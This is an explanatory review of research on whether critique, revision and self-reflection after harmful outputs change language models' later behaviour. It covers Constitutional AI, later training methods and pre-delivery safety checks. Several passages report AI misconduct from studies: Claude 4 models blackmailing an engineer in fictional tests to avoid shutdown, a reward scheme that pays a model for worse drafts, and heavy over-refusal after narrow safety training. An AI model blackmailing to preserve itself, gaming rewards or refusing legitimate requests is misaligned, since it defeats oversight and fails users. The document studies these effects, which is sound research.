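# Does critique or self-revision after a harmful output reduce later harmful behaviour in language models?

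## What the question is and how it can be tested

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer requests and refuse dangerous ones. This training sometimes fails, and the model produces a harmful output, which is an answer or action that helps someone do harm or is itself abusive, dangerous or dishonest. When the model carries out a harmful request instead of refusing it, the failure is called harmful compliance.

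After a model produces a harmful output, somebody can ask it what was wrong with its answer, ask it to write a better one, or supply a better one themselves. Researchers disagree about whether any of these steps improves the model's later behaviour, and some think they can make it worse.

### One bad answer and four continuations

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model agrees at once and recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. The conversation can then continue in at least four ways.

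- Nobody comments. The user moves on to another request and the bad answer stays where it is.
- Someone asks for a critique, a statement of what is wrong with the answer. The model replies that breaking into another person's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
- Someone asks for the critique and then for a revision, a rewritten version of the answer. The model now advises strongly against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
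- Someone states the right answer and leaves it at that: getting onto a neighbour's network takes the neighbour's permission, and many people will share a guest password if asked. Nothing in the message says that the model did wrong. This is corrective feedback without blame.

The critique and the revision follow the wording of Bai and colleagues, who collected revised answers to train a model on them. The last continuation is invented. "Reflection" is a looser term for any text in which a model examines its own answer or reasoning, whether or not it then rewrites anything.

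Now suppose the user's next message asks how to read a flatmate's texts without her noticing. The model's later conduct is how it responds to this request and to any others that come after the harmful output. All four conversations contain the same harmful output and the same new request, and differ only in the text between the output and the request.

### Why the next reply can change at all

A language model computes the probability of each next word from its context and its weights, written P(next word | context; weights). The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model takes as input, including any standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers. A critique typed into a chat changes the context but not the weights.

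The model's earlier answers count as much as anything else in that text. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how previous responses become context for later behaviour. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer sends the whole conversation with every request. (A beta feature avoids this by letting the server hold the conversation for a few minutes.) The guide adds that programmers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's own, which is important for experiments.

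Changing a model's weights requires training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, and whatever the model learns from it carries over into every later conversation. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compare learning a fact through training with reading it in the prompt. They use invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it gets cold. They train one copy of a model on the fact and then question it without showing it the fact, so anything it knows must be stored in its weights. The unchanged original gets the same question with the fact written into its prompt, and it no longer has the fact once that sentence is removed.

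Critique and revision inside a chat affect later output as part of the prompt. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, classifies them as methods that refine reasoning within a single episode without updating the model's weights.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A correction can succeed in three different places.

Revision can produce a better version of the same answer, as it plainly does in the wifi example. Researchers often score such rewrites with a preference model, which is trained to score answers as people, or another model, would rank them.

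Critique or self-revision can improve the model's behaviour later in the same conversation. The flatmate request tests for this effect. When the model replies, its context contains the critique, the revision and, unless someone has deleted it, the original bad answer. Any of these could make the reply better or worse.

Or it can improve behaviour in fresh sessions, new conversations that contain nothing from earlier ones. If the weights are fixed and the context is empty, an earlier correction cannot affect the reply. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), an audit of six chatbots, measures behaviour in fresh sessions separately from repair within a session. It counts a repair within the session when the model acknowledges the harm and agrees with the criticism. It then submits the original request again in fresh sessions, on the same day and seven days later. Neither measurement covers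 a new request later in the same conversation, as in the flatmate example.

In consumer products, opening a new chat does not always start a fresh session. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats and saved memories when the memory feature is on. Users can avoid this by starting a temporary chat and choosing the unpersonalized option, though ChatGPT may still use limited safety-relevant context in rare high-risk situations. OpenAI may also use personal chats to improve its models if the user has left that setting on, according to the same page. A correction could therefore affect later conversations in two ways: the product could put stored text back into the context, or training could change the weights. Both require a further step after the chat, so the model's agreement that it was wrong is not enough.

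### The measure

For later conduct, the effect of an intervention is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(later harm | harmful answer + intervention) − P(later harm | harmful answer, no comment)

A negative number means that the intervention helps. A positive one means that silence would have been better.

The test also needs a second baseline, a conversation with no harmful answer in it, because a harmful answer may itself make further harm more likely. If it does, an intervention could lead to better behaviour than in the no-comment conversation and still leave the model behaving worse than it did at the start. The difference in later behaviour between the no-comment conversation and the second baseline is the effect of the harmful answer itself.

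The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In this example, each kind of conversation ends with the flatmate request, and judges mark whether the reply helps with the spying.

| Conversation (all figures invented) | Latest version of the wifi answer is harmful | Reply to the flatmate request is harmful | Effect compared with no comment | Gap to a conversation with no harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
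| No harmful answer | none given | 6% | – | 0 |
| Harmful answer, no comment | 100% | 20% | 0 | +14 points |
| Harmful answer, critique | 100% | 17% | −3 points | +11 points |
| Harmful answer, critique and revision | 10% | 26% | +6 points | +20 points |
| Harmful answer, right answer supplied | 100% (the model rewrites nothing) | 11% | −9 points | +5 points |

In the row with the revision, the model helps with the spying more often than if nobody had said anything, even though the rewriting works nine times out of ten. Anyone who scored only the rewritten answers would call the revision a success. The model writes the new wifi answer and the reply about the flatmate from different contexts, so a score for one can't replace a score for the other. Conversely, in the row with the right answer, the model never improves its own answer, but its later conduct regains 9 of the 14 points lost through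 the bad answer, or about two thirds.

Detecting a difference of this size takes many conversations. With 200 in each row, 20% and 26% are 40 and 52 harmful replies, and the 95% margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 8 points either way, so the true effect could well be zero. With 2,000 in each row, the margin shrinks to under 3 points. It also helps to report the difference in percentage points, because "thirty per cent more harm" could describe a rise from 20% to 26% or from 1% to 1.3%.

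Many safety papers report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful requests that the model carries out. This rate can stand in for the probabilities above if the requests come after the harmful answer and are the same in every condition. A careful study will also include harmless requests, because an intervention that made the model refuse everything would appear successful if only harm were measured. An assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but, as Bai and colleagues remark, completely useless.

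The closest published relative of this measure comes from a setting without any villains in it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studies small models that operate software tools and sometimes issue a command that fails. He takes the probability that the model writes that same command and computes it in three contexts: before the attempt, after the attempt with a neutral acknowledgement, and after the attempt with an error message. The total change then splits exactly in two:

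log P(after error) − log P(before) = [log P(after neutral) − log P(before)] + [log P(after error) − log P(after neutral)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the failed command in the context, and the second is the added effect of marking it as a failure. The gaps in the invented table can be split the same way. For critique and revision, 14 points of the 20-point gap to the clean conversation come from the bad answer and 6 from the intervention. Gumaan can use the probability of one exact string because a command is short and fixed. Harmful replies can be worded in too many ways for that, so a study of harm has to generate many replies and have someone judge them.

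### Building the comparison conversations

The "no comment" and "no harmful answer" baselines can each be set up in more than one way. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gets a clean baseline by sending the final user message on its own, and compares the model's answer with its answer to the same message after the full conversation. In the wifi case, this would remove too much, because the user's request for hacking help would go along with the bad answer, and that request might by itself make a model warier of the flatmate question. Li and colleagues, who study ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding, keep every user message and replace the model's earlier answers with the single word "Acknowledged", which isolates the effect of those answers much better.

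Replacing an answer with "Acknowledged" also shortens the conversation, and length alone might affect the results. To control for this, they add a version that repeats "Acknowledged" until it is as long as the answer it replaces. The no-comment conversation needs a similar control because critique and revision add two requests and two replies. Neutral filler of the same length would make up the difference.

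The user's later requests also have to be held constant. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) discusses experiments in which people talk to chatbots. It separates the effect of a single message from the effect of the conversation that follows, because both parties shape what comes next. A live user who has just seen a model apologise may ask for something milder, or push harder. If later harm then changes, researchers can't tell whether the model or the user caused the change. Fixing the later requests in advance removes this problem, but the test then doesn't show how real users would react.

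If experimenters wait for each model to misbehave on its own, different models will produce different failures. Gumaan therefore fixes the failing command in advance, reasoning that larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so a comparison would mix up the effect of the model with the difficulty of its errors. Interfaces like Anthropic's let an experimenter insert the same harmful answer in every test, but inserted text may not affect a model the way its own text does. *Thought Branches* (2025), which inserts sentences into models' written reasoning, cautions that text from a human or another model often reads as out of place, and that models may ignore or quickly overwrite it. A sensible compromise is to let the model produce its harmful answer once, then replay it word for word in every condition.

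### What a correction is made of

People seldom correct a model with one clean ingredient. "No, you got that wrong, you can't go into someone's network without permission" contains at least these:

- a negative verdict (the answer was bad);
- attribution of fault to the model (*you* got it wrong);
- the right answer (permission comes first);
- an author, here the user, though it could be the model itself, another model or a piece of software.

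Real users combine them in different ways. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts the negative feedback in chat logs into four categories taken from earlier work. In "make aware without correction", the user only says that the answer was wrong, while in "make aware with correction" the user also says how to fix it. The other two categories are rephrasing the request and asking for missing information, and in those the user may never state a verdict.

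Researchers' own prompts also combine several ingredients. In the wifi example, the researchers ask the model to "identify specific ways" in which its last response is harmful. This wording assumes that the response was harmful and attributes the harm to the assistant before the model writes anything. The model then writes the critique and a revision containing the right answer. Comparing "critique and revision" with no intervention therefore changes all four ingredients at once. Even a neutral request can imply a verdict. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, warn that repeatedly prompting a model for a new answer can hint that the previous one was wrong. They include a control that keeps the model's candidate answers and removes only the reflections on them.

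Who writes the critique deserves more attention than it usually gets. In their critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish correction by the same model from correction that involves a different one, and explicit feedback from direct rewriting with no feedback step. They also criticise studies of self-correction for often failing to define their question in enough detail to test it. The same critique can appear in the model's turn or in a user's turn, and whether its placement matters needs to be tested.

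A test should vary the ingredients one at a time because changing one feature of a text can easily change others. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, note that changes in natural language are "rarely one-dimensional" and may also shift a passage's topic or meaning. Adding blame to a correction, for example, also makes it longer and ruder. A fair test of blame would therefore compare two messages by the same author, of about the same length, that both include the verdict and the right answer, where one says "that answer was wrong" and the other says "you were wrong".

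The full set of such comparisons is manageable, with eleven conditions. A comment can contain neither verdict nor blame, a verdict alone, or a verdict with blame, since blame without a verdict makes no sense. It can also include or omit the right answer, and either the model or someone else can write it. That gives twelve combinations, but two contain no message and count as a single "no comment" condition. Running all eleven has an advantage over adding one element at a time to "no comment", because elements can interact. For example, the right answer might help when it comes alone and do nothing when it comes with blame, and only a comparison that includes both versions would detect this.

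## The case for training a model on its own revised answers: Constitutional AI

A correction typed into a chat has no effect on the next chat unless someone stores it or trains a model on it. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried such training on a large scale. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained a model on the rewrites, and the resulting assistant behaved better in new conversations. They called the method Constitutional AI, after the short list of written principles (the "constitution") that guides the rewriting. It matters here as the origin of a family of techniques, although developers have moved on from the 2022 recipe. Because the model learned from the rewrites, its improvement may not show that criticism itself improves a model's later conduct.

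### From a bad answer to a training example

Bai and colleagues start with an assistant trained only to be helpful, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the preference model scores highly. An assistant trained only to be helpful tends to go along with harmful requests, so it produces many harmful answers to revise. The supervised stage then works as follows.

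1. The researchers give the assistant a prompt designed to provoke harm. In the wifi example, the assistant responds by recommending VeryEasyHack.
2. They draw one of 16 principles at random. Each consists of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision. Many of the principles address harm in general and overlap heavily, while others target particular kinds of harm.
3. They add the critique request to the conversation, and the assistant criticises its answer.
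4. They add the revision request, and the assistant writes a new answer.
5. They put the revision where the original answer stood. The conversation again consists of one request and one answer, so they can draw another principle and repeat the process, four times in all.
6. They fine-tune a pretrained model, which so far has only learned to predict text, on the user's request followed by the revised answer.

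The assistant sometimes wrote a critique when the researchers wanted a revision. They dealt with this by putting worked examples of both in the prompt.

Constitutional AI used 182,831 harmful prompts. People had written 42,496 of them while trying to bait a model, and a model generated the other 140,335. Each prompt had four critique-revision pairs, giving about 731,000 revised answers. The training data also included two of the helpful assistant's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests, to keep the new model useful.

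### Four rounds of criticism

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later revisions changed much less. In one published example, a user wants to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the assistant suggests going when the store is busy and taking small things like gum and batteries. The first critique correctly identifies this as practical advice for committing a crime, and the first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. The second critique describes that answer as perfect, and the second revision barely changes it. The third revision condemns theft more firmly, as the third critique recommends. The fourth critique warns that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation doesn't involve a child, and the final revision no longer mentions the law.

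Critiques like the fourth were common. In samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Even so, the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

Average harmlessness scores from preference models trained on human judgements also rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers advise caution about the later gains, because preference models become less reliable at high scores. More recently, *Statutory AI* (2026) reported that four critique-revision rounds, with no training afterwards, cut the share of harmful answers by at least 42 percentage points according to two AI judges.

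To test whether the critiques helped, Bai and colleagues also had models revise their answers directly, without a critique first. In small models, revisions that followed a critique scored as more harmless. In large models, the two kinds of revision scored about the same, with the critiqued ones very slightly ahead. The researchers kept the critiques anyway, partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They then trained all their models on critiqued revisions, so their work doesn't show whether training on direct revisions would have produced a worse assistant.

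Better critiques might have made more difference. According to *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weaker model improve a stronger model's answers on reasoning and alignment tasks, and poor critiques reduce the gain. Good critiques seem to help even when they don't match the answer being revised. If so, much of their value may come from general guidance about what a good answer needs, which a model could also get without being told it had made a mistake.

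### How the trained models behaved

Crowdworkers tested the finished models in new conversations, choosing the better of two models' replies at each step. The researchers calculated Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, from 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness across 24 versions of the models. Because the conversations were new, the scores measure how the models behave in fresh sessions.

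The supervised model was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant that had written the original answers. It was more harmful than an assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than both assistants. Crowdworkers were told that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question over the one that dodged it. Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered the scores of the assistant trained with human harmlessness labels, which often dodged questions.

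The supervised stage was meant mainly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, by moving its answers close to the desired kind so that the second stage needs less exploration. The supervised model then writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. A preference model learns from these choices and from human choices about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

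This stage brought the larger gains. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as significantly more harmless than both the supervised model and the assistants trained with human feedback, without a great loss of helpfulness. The models almost never dodged a question and usually explained their objections. The basic version of this stage uses no written criticism of the assistant, only a choice of the better of two answers.

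Models trained for too long became overly harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then assured the user of their own worth and offered to listen. Bai and colleagues attribute this to Goodharting, in which training raises a model's score so far that the score no longer reflects what it was meant to measure. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading samples.

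### What the training examples leave out

The fine-tuning in step 6 adjusts the weights to raise this quantity, summed over all the examples:

log P(revised answer | user's request; weights)

The harmful answer isn't in it, and neither is the critique. Compare the situation of a model that somebody has just corrected in a chat:

P(reply | request, harmful answer, critique, revision, new request; fixed weights)

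When a model is fine-tuned on its revised answers, it learns from an example in which an assistant was asked about hacking a neighbour's wifi and answered well straight away. The example leaves out the original harmful answer, which recommended an app called VeryEasyHack. This is closer to corrective feedback without blame than to a reprimand. When a model only revises its answer within a conversation, the harmful answer, critique and revision all stay in the context, and the weights don't change. Bai and colleagues measured how the first procedure affected later behaviour but did not test the second, and a good result from one is no evidence about the other.

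In the supervised stage, the helpful-only assistant writes the harmful answers, the critiques and the revisions, but its weights don't change. The revisions are used to fine-tune a pretrained model, which wrote none of this text. (The paper's abstract refers to fine-tuning "the original model", but the description of the method specifies a pretrained model.) So the improvement can't come from a model learning from criticism of its own harmful answers.

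Later versions of the method keep the same arrangement. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Mistral model on pairs of initial prompt and revised answer, and its instructions to the reviser forbid direct reference to the initial answer. A revision that opened with "I apologise for my earlier suggestion" would train the model to apologise for something that isn't in the conversation.

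A model's harmful answers are useful in training because they show developers which prompts need work. In *GR-SAP* (2026), a guardrail model (a separate model that checks for unsafe content) identifies a model's unsafe answers so that safe revisions can replace them in the training data. The resulting model can be safer than the original. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of these cases, since a model has little to learn from prompts it already handles well.

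Developers can even train a model on its own safe answers without any critique or revision. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled a model's answers to each prompt and counted how often a judge found them harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on the hardest prompts, each paired with a safe answer the model had produced. On two small Llama models, the attack success rate fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%.

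However, the models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks, with refusals rising from 14–22% to 74–94%. When Gupta and colleagues mixed in an equal number of such harmless requests, refusals fell to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one, while attack success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Training on good answers is evidently enough to change later behaviour without any critique. But training on too narrow a set of them also makes a model refuse too much, which is presumably why Bai and colleagues included the ordinary requests.

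### Llama 3-8B learns the emojis too

The original Constitutional AI work used a model with 52 billion parameters. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the method on Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion. Zhang first taught the model to hold a conversation, then had it answer harmful prompts from an Anthropic dataset and critique and revise its answers. Zhang then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 prompts paired with their final revisions. For the second stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two answers, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 such choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones and needs no separate preference model.

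The attack success rate on HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of about 41%. The abstract misattributes this result to MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality. Helpfulness on MT-Bench fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss was in the second turn of the conversation, where the score fell by one point, compared with about 0.2 in the first.

Zhang tested only the final model, so we can't tell how much of the safety gain came from the revised answers and how much from GPT-4o's choices. The study does show that something like the full method can make a small model safer in new sessions. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) examines the separate question of whether small models write useful critiques of their own harmful answers.

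The model also began to repeat itself. At the end of some answers, it thanked the user, wished them a great day and invited further questions, over and over. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had learned to repeat and extended the pattern to whole sentences. This fits the view that a model learns from whatever is in the revised answers, including things the critiques didn't ask for, such as the emojis.

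Zhang concludes more broadly that the ability to self-improve emerges only in larger models. A single run on one small model, with visibly dirty training data, is weak evidence for this.

A later student project, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, applied the data explanation. Zhang told the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, looping sentences and cut-off endings while preserving each answer's meaning and keeping every refusal a refusal. Zhang cleaned the revisions this way before fine-tuning, and then cleaned the pairs of answers before GPT-4o judged them, in case the repetition had returned.

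Training went smoothly, and by the end the model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one in 68% of pairs, up from 32% early in the run. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model stopped repeating itself or kept its safety gains. Zhang wrote tests for harm, helpfulness and repetition but did not run them on the finished models.

### Training that carries over to unlike situations

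A model that has learned good answers to harmful questions may still act badly when it has tools and a goal of its own. Anthropic saw this with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of training data to see which would stop this behaviour and whether the improvement would extend beyond the tests.

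Their main measure is the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios. They then generated such examples with extra instructions that led the model to discuss its values openly, and removed those instructions before training. They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

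| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None of the data below | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas, answers rewritten (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
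| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas, answers not rewritten | 19% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from scenarios resembling the tests, even though giving advice in a chat is very different from being tempted to blackmail somebody. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests without improving behaviour on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

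The last two rows of the table are the best recent evidence for training on revised answers. To produce the advice data, Claude first drafted an answer under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, now a long statement of how Claude should think and act. A new instance of Claude then read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. Leaving out the rewriting raised misconduct to 19%, not far below the rate with no such training. Leaving out the step in which Claude polished the users' questions made almost no difference.

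The rewriting step clearly descends from the 2022 method, but its drafts were attempts at good advice, written with the constitution in view. The second Claude was mostly turning decent answers into excellent ones and had no harmful compliance to repair. Kutasov and colleagues also describe the step as a review and a rewrite, with no separate written critique. So the large effect of rewriting comes from training a model on better answers, and doesn't show how a model responds to being told that it did harm.

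Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action alone. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, because the assistant behaves well in both sets of examples and they differ mainly in the amount of ethical reasoning. In these answers the assistant explains its good behaviour rather than criticising bad behaviour, so a model can learn the reasons without reading an account of its own failures.

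Training data other than revised answers can also reduce harmful behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave admirably, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of these methods work. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and a low score in a handful of invented scenarios can't rule out misconduct elsewhere.

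### Putting the critique into the training data

A developer could also train on the draft, the critique and the revision together. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) did this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been modified to answer harmful requests. Training began with 500 examples, each containing a harmful prompt, a draft, a reflection on it and a revision. The reflections came from a checklist of 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

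After this first step the model was still largely unsafe, even though the researchers scored only its revisions. Attack success was above 60% on all six of their general safety benchmarks, and it had risen on two, in one case from 41% to 61%. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because the researchers counted an answer as harmful whenever the model failed to produce a revision. They had also meant the 500 examples only to teach the format. They didn't do a matching run on 500 plain pairs of prompt and revision, so the result can't show that including the critiques did any damage.

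Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for good drafts, good revisions and improvement from one to the other. After 100 updates, average attack success on the same benchmarks was 18.7%, compared with 34.9% for a model that had 100 steps of DPO instead. The drafts still contained harmful content, which Dineen and colleagues expected longer training to remove.

Their own reward formula gives reason for doubt. If R₁ is the score of the draft and R₂ the score of a revision that improves on it, the reward is

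R₁ + R₂ + 10 × (R₂ − R₁) = 11R₂ − 9R₁

For a revision of any given quality, the model receives more reward when its draft is worse, so this training gives it an incentive to misbehave first and correct itself afterwards.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed the rewards in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* with this danger in mind. Their method trains a model to apply whatever principles a deployer writes into its instructions, including ones it has not seen before. For each request, the model drafts an answer, assesses it against the principles, and decides whether to keep or revise it. If it revises, it writes a critique and a new answer, all in one go.

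Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns the format from examples in which it wrote the draft and GPT-4.1, a larger model, wrote the rest. Two thirds of these examples contain a revision. In the second phase, reinforcement learning improves the reasoning. A judge compares the revision with the model's own draft, and separately compares that draft with one from a frozen copy of the original model. The second comparison penalises a model that writes bad drafts to make its revisions look good. Each training example comes with 8 to 15 principles from a pool of 125, so memorising one fixed set would help the model little.

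Bell and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles held out of training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of two answers followed the principles better. The trained models won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons with the original models, which had the same principles in their instructions. They won 66.8–86.9% when the original models were also explicitly prompted to critique and revise, so training in critique and revision improved adherence to the principles more than prompting alone did.

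Clear violations of the principles also fell, by between 1.3 and 8.2 percentage points relative to the original models. To check the AI judge, the researchers hired 162 people to compare some of the answers. When there was a clear majority, it favoured the new method 85% of the time. The final answers were on average about twice as long as those from prompted critique and revision, but the win rates changed little when the researchers compared only answers of similar length.

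They also trained one of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, with a replica of the 2022 Constitutional AI procedure. The version trained with their own method beat this model in about 77% of comparisons. The comparison favours the newer method because the judge scored adherence to new principles, while Constitutional AI was designed to instil a fixed set. On financial questions, giving the Constitutional AI model the principles in its instructions cut the newer method's win rate to 59%.

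Each of these tests uses a single request. The model criticises a draft before giving its final answer, and no further request follows, so the gains apply only to that answer, and the tests don't measure how the model behaves after a harmful one. The training also did not make the model more resistant to harmful requests in general. Bell and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, before and after training, with no principles in its instructions. The attack success rate was 7.5% both times.

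## The case for having a model check and revise an answer before it is delivered

A developer can run the critique-and-revision loop of Constitutional AI while people are using the model, without training on the results, and deliver only the revised answer. This doesn't change the model's behaviour in a fresh session, but the user never receives the harmful draft.

The argument for checking an answer before delivery is that a model can often recognise harm in its own text even though it failed to avoid that harm while writing. Partway through a harmful answer, the most likely next words are also harmful. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, as Phan, Li and Lei (2025) note in *Think Twice, Generate Once*. Once an attacker has got past the point where a refusal would normally begin, little stops the model from continuing. Judging whether the finished text is harmful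 is a different and probably easier task.

Phan and colleagues found that two safety-trained models assigned clearly higher probabilities of harm to harmful answers than to ordinary ones, and even a model without safety training separated them reasonably well. *ThinkSafe* (2026) starts from the premise that models that comply with harmful requests often still have the knowledge to identify the harm. However, *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* reports that safety-trained models often fail to verify whether their own responses are safe. Experiments with actual checks suggest that their success depends heavily on how well the request disguises the harm.

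### Early tests of moral self-correction

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested whether a model would avoid harmful outputs if simply told to. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* reports their three experiments on models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

- **Stereotypes.** A grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.
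- **Pronouns.** The model fills in a missing pronoun in a sentence about, for example, a nurse. The researchers compare its choices with the proportion of women in each occupation in the United States.
- **Admissions.** The model decides whether a student should get into a law school course, and only the student's race varies.

The researchers asked each question on its own, then with a request to avoid bias, and then with that request and room for the model to reason about how to follow it. For the largest model, the request and reasoning together cut the stereotype score by 84%. In the pronoun test, large models could either ignore the employment figures or match them closely, depending on the instruction. In the admissions test, the largest model favoured white students by 3 percentage points without the request, but overcorrected with the request and reasoning, favouring Black students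 by 7 points.

The ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that models of this size can both follow instructions and grasp concepts such as discrimination. The threshold applies to the models of that time, and several experiments below succeed with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. More importantly, the request to avoid bias came before the answer, so the model was not correcting anything it had already said, despite the term "self-correction". The experiments show that a model may have relevant knowledge it doesn't use until asked.

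Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, tested reflection on finished answers. They collected 927 French sentences, 445 of them offensive, that three models had all translated into English. They then asked each model to review its translations, to see whether it would withdraw the offensive ones and keep the rest. GPT-4o-mini caught 75.8% of the offensive translations and kept 97.8% of the harmless ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash also kept the harmless ones but caught only 36.3% of the offensive ones. Llama 3.2 3B sorted 56.9% of all the sentences correctly, compared with the 52% it would have scored by leaving every translation alone.

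The extra wording in the prompt might have caused the improvement by itself. To check this, the researchers told the models to watch for unsafe content in the French text, without showing them a translation. GPT-4o-mini caught just as many offensive sentences this way but kept only 82.9% of the harmless ones. For this model, reflection produced fewer false alarms than the warning did, but no better detection. Liu and colleagues attribute the fewer false alarms to the model having both the French and the English to judge from. Gemini did better with the warning than with reflection, so reflection isn't better for every model.

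GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy also varied with the wording of the request to reflect, from 63.1% to 86.8%. At least for GPT-4o-mini, reflection was much less useful for school mathematics than for spotting offensive language. In mathematics, prompts that made a model change more of its wrong answers also made it change more of its right ones.

### Progressive Self-Reflection

A check can also interrupt a model partway through an answer. Progressive Self-Reflection, a method from Phan and colleagues, works on tokens, the words and parts of words that a model produces one at a time.

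1. The model writes 32 tokens of its answer.
2. The program running the model pauses it and inserts a sentence about checking whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. The sentence stops just before the verdict.
3. The program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible next words. It flags the text if P("harmful" | check, text so far) > P("harmless" | check, text so far).
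4. If the text passes, the program removes the check and the model continues for another 32 tokens.
5. If the text fails, the program goes back to the last point that passed. The model writes a new continuation from there, or the program substitutes a safe reply.

The model never explains what is wrong. Its critique amounts to a one-word verdict, which the program deletes along with the harmful text.

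The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, the set of harmful requests that Zhang used for Llama 3-8B. The first model was only pretrained, while the other two were also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Number of checks | Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.39% | 77.47% | 44.44% |
| 1 | 14.04% | 11.11% | 6.77% |
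| 2 | 10.10% | 9.85% | 5.15% |
| 8 | 5.56% | 6.57% | 3.84% |
| Until the answer ends | 5.45% | 5.86% | 3.23% |

A single check achieves most of the reduction. The two instruction-trained models' scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. The result for the pretrained model suggests that a model can learn to tell harmful text from harmless text without being trained to refuse.

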